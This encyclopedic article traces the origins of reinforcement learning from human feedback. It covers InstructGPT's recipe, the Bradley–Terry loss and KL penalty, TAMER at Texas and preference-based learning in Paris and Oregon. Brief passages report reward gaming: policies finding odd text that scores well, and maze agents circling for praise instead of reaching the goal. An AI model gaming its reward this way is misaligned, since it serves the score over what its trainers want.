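# Institutional origins of reinforcement learning from human feedback

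## What the method consists of, and what it means for a step to be necessary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People look at samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better ones. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score behaviour that nobody has reviewed. Developers then train the first system to produce behaviour that scores higher. They now use the method mostly on language models, the programs behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and it became widely known outside the field when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

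University researchers were training agents from human approval by 2009 and from human comparisons by 2011, work that led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI and DeepMind brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, and OpenAI applied it to language models from 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to papers of 2021 and 2022. It notes that the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind paper used an older label, preference-based reinforcement learning, for learning from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats RLHF as one of several stages that now follow a language model's initial training, alongside imitation of example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable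 solutions, such as mathematics.

Several institutions can claim a share of the credit. To compare their claims one has to know what the parts are.

### The parts

The method starts with a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model continues the text it is given, which is not the same as answering. In an example from Lambert, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

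The standard recipe for getting from the first kind of model to the second comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement. The contractors first wrote good answers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

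For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one careful reading of a prompt yields a lot of data. Contractors could instead score each answer, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. People still disagree when they compare answers. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly that their model learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

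The reward model is a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The InstructGPT team trained theirs on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the system with 175 billion, because it saved computing power and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The system in training is called the policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. For a language model, the action is the next token. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In most early work on language models, that algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small, limited steps. This stage of InstructGPT used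 about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model replaces human judgements here because reinforcement learning needs far more of them than anyone could afford to buy.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison says only which of two answers someone preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such choices to scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

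P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win.

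Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison it computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would prefer the first answer roughly three times out of four. If the contractor did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (using the natural logarithm). If the contractor preferred the other answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

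Only the gap between scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss as scores of 2 and 1, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but a tired contractor can click the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that any response was random. Their method compared trajectory segments, which were one- to two-second clips of an agent playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and scored each clip by summing its predicted rewards. The formula otherwise carried over to text unchanged.

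### The charge for drifting

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those it learned from. A policy that chases the score without restraint will sooner or later find strange text that scores well and that no person would like. RLHF on language models therefore adds a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The policy is trained on this penalised reward:

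R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, and π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answer. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

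With a β of 0.1, an answer with a score of 2 and a log-ratio of 5 has a penalised reward of 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A log-ratio of 5 means that the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the answer. A second answer with a score of 1.8 and a log-ratio of 1 has a penalised reward of 1.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. The penalty reverses the order of the two answers, so the policy learns to favour the second, whose probability is closer to the reference model's.

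Ziegler and colleagues, who credited the penalty to earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, used it to keep the policy's output varied and within the range where the reward model can be trusted. In their experiments on writing style it was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty does not fully prevent over-optimization, some of which Lambert regards as unavoidable because the reward model only approximates what people want. Ouyang and colleagues found that even with the penalty their model got worse at some standard language tests, and they mixed ordinary next-token training back in to limit the damage.

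### Three questions about credit

People who argue about who deserves credit for RLHF tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether an earlier group's step is part of the later method. The second is whether the later group took the step from the earlier one. The third is whether someone else would otherwise have supplied it, and if so, how much later.

It is usually easy to tell whether something is an ingredient, since the early recipes are public. The Bradley–Terry formula plainly is one. PPO is one in a looser sense, because the method needs a reinforcement learning algorithm but not PPO specifically. Christiano and colleagues used two others in 2017. The KL penalty is part of RLHF as practised on language models, but it was not part of the 2017 recipe, which had no pretrained policy to stay close to.

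It is harder to show that one method descends from another, because methods can be similar without one having influenced the other. TAMER, a system from the University of Texas, learned from a person who scored an agent's actions as it performed them, and Lambert lists it among the first approaches similar to modern RLHF. Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER but described its algorithm as less similar to theirs. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Such specific acknowledgements are much stronger evidence of influence than a place in a long list of related work.

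Shared staff and released code are also evidence of descent. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 paper and OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language models, in 2019. Christiano and Jan Leike, another 2017 co-author, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which states that its method follows the 2019 work and its 2020 successor. The descent is very well documented within OpenAI, but the evidence is weaker for outside groups. Ziegler and colleagues released code for reward modelling and fine-tuning, a small model and some of their labels, so another group could have built on their work without meeting them, though the release alone does not prove that any did.

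A step is counterfactually necessary if, without it, the later method would have been missing or long delayed because nobody else was about to supply it. An idea can be an ingredient of the method, and demonstrably inherited, and still fail this test if a rival group was six months behind. The length of the delay matters as much as whether the method would have appeared at all. Nobody can observe the history in which the step did not happen, so all the evidence is indirect.

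The best evidence that a group's work wasn't necessary is probably that another group did the same thing independently at about the same time. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Weiwei Cheng and colleagues, with introducing preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011, which makes it hard to argue that the general idea depended on either. Something similar happened with text in 2019, when Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from human evaluations of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues cited this as concurrent work, but noted that their own interest was in more tasks and larger scale. If two groups both drew on the same earlier paper, however, that paper may still have been necessary even though the idea didn't depend on either group alone.

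Participants' own accounts are another source. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work of 2017 to 2020 against critics who thought it had sped up AI development. He argued that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that other people would have done it. Few people were better placed to know, but he had a stake in the answer, since the charge against him weakens if the work made little difference. One critic in the comments pointed out that if others would have done the work regardless, its benefits for safety shrink along with its harms. The reply was that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters.

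If another technique did nearly the same job at the time, losing RLHF would have made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT 78 and 79 percent of the time. They preferred it about 73 percent of the time over a model given supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' own answers. That is a clear preference, but it does not show that a product built on supervised fine-tuning alone would have failed. Commenters under Christiano's essay argued over this point using two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had PPO against a reward model. One of them called the difference real but modest, though the two models may also have differed in their underlying data.

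A substitute shows that a step was unnecessary only if it was available in time. Direct preference optimization, introduced in May 2023 and adopted by many developers, trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. But it solves the same penalised problem already formulated for RLHF, and it appeared after ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence that anyone could have done without RLHF in 2019.

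The table lists the steps whose necessity is disputed. It draws on the chronology in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) for the work on language models.

| Year | Institution | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | University of Texas | TAMER: an agent learns a model of a trainer's approval and acts on it |
| 2011 | Paris laboratories (Akrour and colleagues); independently, Cheng and colleagues | Preference-based reinforcement learning: the goal comes from comparisons |
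| 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | A reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips, at the scale of deep reinforcement learning |
| 2016–2020 | Groups outside the safety teams | Human feedback for translation, dialogue and summaries; a KL penalty on text |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Reward model, KL penalty and PPO together on a pretrained language model |
| 2020 | OpenAI | Summaries trained on pairwise human comparisons |
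| 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT, then ChatGPT: the method on general instructions and in a mass product |
| 2022 | Anthropic | A general assistant trained to be helpful and harmless |
| 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow, a dialogue system trained with human feedback |

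## TAMER: training agents by approval at the University of Texas, 2008–2017

In August 2008, W. Bradley Knox, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, and Peter Stone, a computer scientist there, introduced a program called TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches an agent play a game and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict which actions will earn approval and chooses those. OpenAI and DeepMind published their paper nine years later, in 2017.

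The main aim was to make agents learn faster. An agent that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, pointed out that a self-driving car should not learn by hitting road barriers. They also wanted people who cannot program to be able to train agents, even on tasks those people could not perform themselves. Another motive was closer to the later case for RLHF. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, noted that some goals, such as driving fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles, are hard to write down as a reward function, and that the right behaviour sometimes depends on what a particular person wants.

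### How the agent learns

At each step the agent is in some state s, such as a Tetris board with a new piece to place, and has a set of possible actions, such as the places where the piece could land. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has a function H(s, a) in mind, which rates each action a in each state. TAMER builds an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a), by regression, the standard technique for predicting a number from past examples. In the early experiments the estimate was a weighted sum of features:

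Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

Here f(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the action and its effects, and w is a list of weights. The Tetris agent used 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It calculated how each placement would change these features.

When the trainer presses a key, the signal h is positive or negative, and the algorithm corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

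w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) f(s, a)

The step size α sets how far one key press can move the weights. Suppose the number of holes is the only feature and its weight starts at zero. The agent places a piece that adds two holes, and the trainer presses the disapproval key, worth −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1. With α at 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. For the next piece, the model predicts −0.4 for a placement that adds two holes and 0 for one that adds none, so the agent picks the second.

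The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't need to try actions at random, because repeated disapproval pushes a bad action's prediction below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. If the trainer presses nothing, the algorithm makes no correction. The trainer may have looked away or left satisfied, and in either case the agent can keep using its current model.

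Key presses also come late. In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one of them, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer reacted to one action, the agent had taken another.

TAMER therefore divides the credit for a key press among recent actions, according to the probability that the trainer was responding to each. If f is the probability density of human reaction delays, an action that lasted from t₂ to t₁ seconds before the key press receives

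credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay fell between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with all delays in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts so fast. The action before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each. The algorithm then blends the features of these actions in the same proportions and compares its prediction for the blend with the key press.

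### Why TAMER looks no further than the next judgement

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight future rewards get. Researchers rarely set it below 0.9 when the reward comes from a program. TAMER in effect sets it to 0, so only the approval that the next action will earn counts.

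Knox and Stone reasoned that a human trainer already considers an action's later effects when judging it. In Mountain Car, for example, the car has to roll backwards to build the momentum it needs to climb the hill. An ordinary learning agent has to discover this from a reward that may arrive many steps later, but a person who understands the task can approve of the backward move as soon as it happens. If each judgement already takes the future into account, the agent doesn't need to add up future judgements, and the problem reduces to ordinary prediction of how the trainer will judge each action.

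Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, acknowledged that such a model can encode what to do but not the purpose of the task, so the trainer has to micromanage. An RLHF policy instead learns to collect reward over a whole game or answer, so it can find behaviour that no trainer had thought of, including ways to collect reward that no trainer intended.

Knox and Stone encountered the second possibility when they tried the longer view themselves, and in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) they called it the "positive circuits" problem. People tend to give more approval than disapproval, so an agent that adds up future approval may collect more by circling through squares where it has earned praise than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode and the praise. Most trainers in their experiment created at least one such loop. Knox and Stone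 put the share at two thirds in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) and at 86.6 percent in their 2014 article.

To fix this, they made the task continuous, so that an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and could go on earning approval. They combined TAMER's model of the trainer with value iteration, a standard planning method, and tested the result, VI-TAMER, in a maze of 30 squares. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 agents learned the task well. When the researchers started these agents from ten squares off the best route, 18 of the 19 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 found another way. No agent trained with a discount factor below 0.9 did. The agents that looked ahead had apparently learned something about where the goal was, as well as which moves the trainer liked.

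This worked only because the maze was tiny. VI-TAMER recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large environment. Knox and Stone also tried a version that concentrated on squares near the agent, as most practical algorithms do. With that version, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250.

### Earlier systems that used approval as raw reward

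People had trained agents with approval before TAMER. Charles Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO that learned from its users' feedback. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal let a trainer reward an agent in a virtual kitchen and added this reward to the environment's own. According to Knox and Stone, both systems passed the human signal to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as reward, and neither built an explicit model of the person's judgement. When the trainer gives no feedback, an algorithm that treats the signal as raw reward will normally count this as a reward of zero, whereas TAMER can keep using its model of the trainer's judgement. Both earlier systems looked ahead, but not far, with discount factors of 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen agent. Stone was also a co-author of the 2006 paper on Cobot.

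### What the experiments found

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. Each had two practice runs, and the results come from a third run. By the third game of that run, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that had learned without a trainer.

| Method | Average lines in game 3 | Average lines at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
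|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster at first but performed far worse in the end. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning rule partly caused the agent's performance to level off so low. They also thought that a weighted sum of 22 features might be able to represent a good way of playing but not a person's ratings.

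Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, and here the advantage was smaller. The experiment compared their agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned for the first 3 attempts and the other for the first 20. On average, the human-trained agents did better than the first version throughout. They beat the second for about five attempts, after which the two were roughly level. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the second version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

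These results support the claim about speed, but they provide less evidence about goals that nobody can write down, because both games have an objective score and the researchers told the trainers to maximise it.

Public money funded the research. Knox and Stone's 2008 paper credits a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Bootstrap Learning programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The 2009 paper credits the same DARPA programme and an NSF Graduate Research Fellowship, which Knox held from 2008 to 2011, according to his University of Texas at Austin page.

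### COACH and Deep TAMER

TAMER assumes that a trainer's rating of an action does not depend on how well the agent is doing overall. Knox and Stone already doubted this in 2008, because trainers seemed likely to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose learning methods that could follow a changing target. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog that was in fact following a script. In the last round, the dog always took the same mediocre route, but people's ratings of the first step of that route depended on how the dog had behaved before. On a scale from −50 to 50, the ratings averaged 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been mediocre all along and −10.8 if it had been good.

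MacGlashan and colleagues, who worked at Brown University, two other universities and the company Cogitai, concluded that feedback measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each signal to make recent actions more or less likely and has no model of the trainer. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer gave many rapid presses to reward the robot for staying still near a ball, and later gave a single press for the same behaviour. TAMER wrongly treated the single press as a lower rating, and the robot drove off.

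That is a strong argument against fitting a model to absolute ratings from a live trainer. COACH addressed this by dropping the model, which took it further from RLHF. Using comparisons is another solution, since a person who sees two clips side by side can choose the better one without keeping to a fixed standard.

COACH used a simple linear policy and hand-made image features. Deep networks came to this line of work with Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas, with Stone among the authors. They published it in September 2017, within months of the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. (A deep version of COACH followed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which tested it in the game Minecraft.)

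Deep TAMER replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that took the screen of the Atari game Bowling as input. People gave feedback by key press, only about 1,000 times in a 15-minute session, so the team first trained part of the network without them to compress two screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100 numbers. They also stored every key press and reused it many times. The agent still chose whichever action had the highest predicted approval.

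Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine people ended up with an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER failed on the same images. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods also failed in the 15 minutes, and they had done poorly at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps. Bowling was the only game tested, and it suits this approach. Its score gives an agent little to learn from, while a person can easily see whether a throw was good.

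Deep TAMER shows little sign of having drawn on the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. Its conference version, dated 2018, cites that paper as similar work and lists differences. The OpenAI and DeepMind method needed a simulator running in the background and about 10 million steps, while Deep TAMER needed a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop. Warnell and colleagues took their formulation from TAMER and their network design from earlier work on Atari games. So researchers would probably have combined human feedback with deep learning in 2017 even without OpenAI and DeepMind. Deep TAMER is much weaker evidence that anyone else was about to combine comparisons, a reward model and large-scale reinforcement learning, because it had only the reward model.

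### Knox's claim to have pioneered RLHF

In *Brad Knox*, a first-person profile from the Future of Life Institute, Knox states that his dissertation "pioneered" the RLHF approach that developers now use on language models. A page also titled *Brad Knox*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, applies the same word more broadly to his work on human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, which won his department's award for the best dissertation of 2012.

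TAMER had the central part of RLHF, a reward model, but it did not use human comparisons or train a policy to maximise the model's output over time. The lack of a trained policy matters even for language models, where the reward model usually scores a complete answer and there is no later reward to consider. TAMER chose each action by scoring every available one, which is easy with four buttons or a few dozen Tetris placements. A question has too many possible answers to score them all, so developers need reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards the good ones.

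The dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, goes further than TAMER. Its last study covers the discounting experiments. In a summary at the University of Texas at Austin, Knox calls them the first reported success in learning from human reward with a high discount factor. By 2012, Knox had a reward model fitted to human feedback and an agent that planned ahead to maximise it. This was RLHF in outline, though the feedback came from key presses instead of comparisons and the agent worked in a maze of 30 squares.

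Knox can fairly call himself a pioneer because he was early and built an essential part. His claim is much weaker if it means that today's method descends from his, because Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 algorithm as closer to Akrour's work on comparisons than to TAMER.

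## Preference-based policy learning in Paris and its contemporaries, 2011–2017

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) built on research on comparisons that came out of swarm robotics, which tries to get many small, cheap robots to work together. Riad Akrour, who finished his doctorate in 2014, did this research with Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag at Inria, France's national computer science institute, and Université Paris-Sud.

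Specifying a goal for a swarm of robots is unusually hard. The goal applies to the whole group, so nobody knows what reward to give a single robot. A person can't readily demonstrate the right behaviour either, because people do not sense or move as the robot does. But someone who watches two attempts can often tell which is better.

### A loop of demonstration and ranking

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, turned such judgements into a training method that repeats four steps:

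1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. An expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones.
3. A ranking algorithm uses all the rankings so far to estimate how good any policy is.
4. The robot searches for a policy that scores well on this estimate and differs from what the expert has already seen. It demonstrates that policy next.

The policy was a small neural network with 121 parameters, which turned readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. Learning which parameter values the expert liked taught the robot very little in practice, because a slight change in one value can make it turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else.

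The team therefore described each demonstration by what the robot sensed and did. Their algorithm groups similar sensor and motor readings into "sensorimotor states". It adds a new state whenever a reading is too far from all existing ones, so nobody has to define what a wall or a target looks like. The algorithm then represents each demonstration as a list, μ, of the share of time the robot spent in each state.

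The ranking model gives each state a weight and scores a demonstration by the weighted sum:

J(μ) = w · μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

If the expert prefers demonstration i to demonstration j, training tries to make the first score exceed the second by at least 1. Any shortfall counts as a loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − (J(μᵢ) − J(μⱼ)))

Suppose there are only two states, open floor with a weight of 0.5 and near a wall with a weight of −0.5. The preferred demonstration spent 80 percent of its time on open floor, so its score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The other spent 30 percent of its time there, so its score is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.2. The gap between the scores is 0.5, and the loss is also 0.5. With weights of 1 and −1, the gap would be 1 and the loss would be zero. A separate penalty on large weights keeps them from growing more than the rankings require. The Bradley–Terry loss used in later RLHF works similarly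 but never quite reaches zero.

Because μ records shares of time, the score is in effect the average value of the moments in the demonstration. The method therefore learns a value for each kind of moment from rankings of whole demonstrations, much as the 2017 reward model later did with a neural network.

The fourth step saves the expert's time. In the main experiment, the algorithm made seven random variants of the best policy so far, ran them, and kept the one that scored highest on the estimate plus a bonus for novelty. It did this ten times, so the robot tried about 70 policies for every one the expert had to judge.

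In that experiment, a robot had to cross a maze in which all places far from a wall looked the same to its sensors. It reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average. A search that used the expert's judgements directly, without the learned estimate, needed 140 policies. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the estimate reduced the number of judgements about tenfold. The estimate did not help in a toy world of 16 squares, where a search for novelty alone found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations and the full method took about 30.

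Although the method was meant to work without a simulator, Akrour and colleagues ran all these experiments in one so that others could reproduce them. They also used fixed rules in place of the expert, such as preferring whichever run came closer to the goal. The results are good evidence that a learned estimate reduces the number of judgements needed, but no evidence that people can reliably rank such runs.

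The European Union paid for Akrour's position through a swarm robotics project called Symbrion. A Franco-Japanese project of the French National Research Agency also contributed. Both projects also funded the team's next paper.

### APRIL: choosing what to show

Thirty-nine demonstrations are still many for an expert to watch, so Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) looked for a better way to choose which one to show next. In their method, APRIL (Active Preference-based Reinforcement Learning), the expert says only whether a new demonstration is better than the best one so far.

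After a few such answers, many different sets of weights are still consistent with what the expert has said. The 2011 method picked one of them. APRIL takes the whole range into account and prefers a demonstration u with a high expected utility of selection:

EUS(u) = average over w of max( w · u, w · u_best )

The expected utility of selection uses a maximum because the expert will keep the old demonstration if the new one is worse. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely and the best demonstration so far is worth 5 under both. A safe candidate is worth 5.5 under both, so its expected utility of selection is 5.5. A risky candidate is worth 8 under one and 2 under the other, which averages 5. But the expert would keep the old demonstration in the second case, so the risky candidate's expected utility of selection is (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5. APRIL would show the risky candidate, and the expert's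 answer would also reveal which set of weights is closer to the truth.

Averaging over every possible set of weights is intractable, so APRIL approximates the average with two representative sets, one for each answer the expert could give.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstration of the task. They tested both methods on Mountain Car, also used for TAMER, and on a simulated cancer treatment in which a policy sets the monthly drug dose for a year. In the cancer task, the preferred outcome was the one with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Rules again supplied the preferences in both tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy after about seven rounds in Mountain Car and two in the cancer task. APRIL matched it after 15 rounds in both, without an expert demonstration.

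### Experts who make mistakes

Neither method did much to account for an expert who gives the wrong answer. Once the team tried a real robot and a real person, they could not ignore errors in the expert's preferences, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reported in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013). They also found that sometimes neither of two demonstrations was better, so they let the expert call a tie.

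Their robot, a small wheeled e-puck, had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. The person touched its front sensors to signal an improvement, its back sensors for a worse attempt and its side sensors for a tie. The robot learned the task after about six judgements. In one of the five runs, the person's third judgement was wrong and taught the robot to value having nothing in sight, but it recovered one round later. The researchers acknowledged that the task was easy. They had reduced the camera image by hand to 16 states and the robot's choices to five movements.

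Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, developed the treatment of mistakes further. Let z be the true difference in utility between two demonstrations, positive if the first is better. The expert has a threshold δ and never errs when the difference is larger than that. For smaller differences, the probability of preferring the first demonstration is

P = 1/2 + z / (2δ)

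Nobody knows δ, and it may change as the person tires or learns, so the method assumes that for each judgement it lies anywhere between 0 and a limit M with equal probability. Averaging over these values gives

P = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + log(M / |z|))

With M set to 1, an expert picks the better demonstration 92 percent of the time if the difference is 0.5, but only about 67 percent of the time if it is 0.1. This fits the common experience that close calls are harder. But the model allows no mistakes when the difference exceeds M, so a careless answer on an obvious pair would rule out the expert's true preferences. The 2017 paper avoids this problem by allowing for random responses.

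The team tested the method on several small problems:

- It took about 30 judgements to reach the target behaviour in a grid of 25 squares.
- A humanoid robot called Nao learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, after 10 judgements when the task had 13 states and 24 when it had 20.
- Two judgements were enough to balance a pole on a cart, and about 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright.

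In the grid, the researchers varied the simulated user's actual competence and the competence the algorithm assumed separately. To their surprise, the user made more mistakes when the algorithm assumed less competence, whatever the user's actual competence. They attributed this to the algorithm learning more slowly under that assumption, so that it kept showing the user poor demonstrations, which are hard to tell apart.

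### Parallel work in Germany, Oregon and California

The 2011 conference proceedings with the first Paris paper also included one by Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park, who were motivated by a problem in medicine. If a treatment can kill the patient, a reward function must include a numerical value for death. Any such value is fairly arbitrary, and it is easier to say that one outcome is worse than another.

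Their method, preference-based policy iteration, ranks actions instead of whole policies. In each of a sample of states, it tries every available action, then follows the current policy to the end. It compares the outcomes to find which actions were better. For every pair of actions, a classifier learns to predict which of the two is better in a given state. The new policy chooses the action that gets the most votes from the classifiers in each state, and the process repeats.

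This method has less in common with the Paris one than their joint credit for introducing preference-based reinforcement learning suggests. It learned no reward function, and it involved no person, since the comparisons came from numerical outcomes, as Fürnkranz, Park and colleagues also made clear in a longer 2012 account. The method is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside Paris was about to build a system that repeatedly consulted an expert and learned to estimate what the expert wanted.

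An approach from Oregon State University came closer. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) objected to the long demonstrations in the first Paris paper. They showed the expert pairs of short clips that began in the same state. Most clips lasted only 10 or 20 time steps. Clips in the bicycle task had 300 steps but covered only a few seconds of riding.

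Their algorithm assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. For any candidate target, let d₁ and d₂ be the expected distances between the two clips and what that candidate would have done from the same start. The probability that the expert prefers the first clip is

P = Φ( (d₂ − d₁) / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic function, and σ sets how error-prone the expert is. If the first clip is at a distance of 1, the second at a distance of 2 and σ is 1, the probability is about 84 percent. Each answer updates the probabilities of the candidate policies. The algorithm samples policies from this updated distribution and acts on the most probable one in the sample.

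To choose a question, the algorithm can draw two plausible policies and look for a starting state from which they behave differently. A slower method considers a set of possible clip pairs and picks the one whose answer should most change the distribution over policies. In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by the slower method were as useful as more than 500 random ones. In the bicycle task and in Acrobot, where a two-jointed robot must swing itself upright, choosing the questions made little difference. An automated expert that knew a good policy answered all the questions. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

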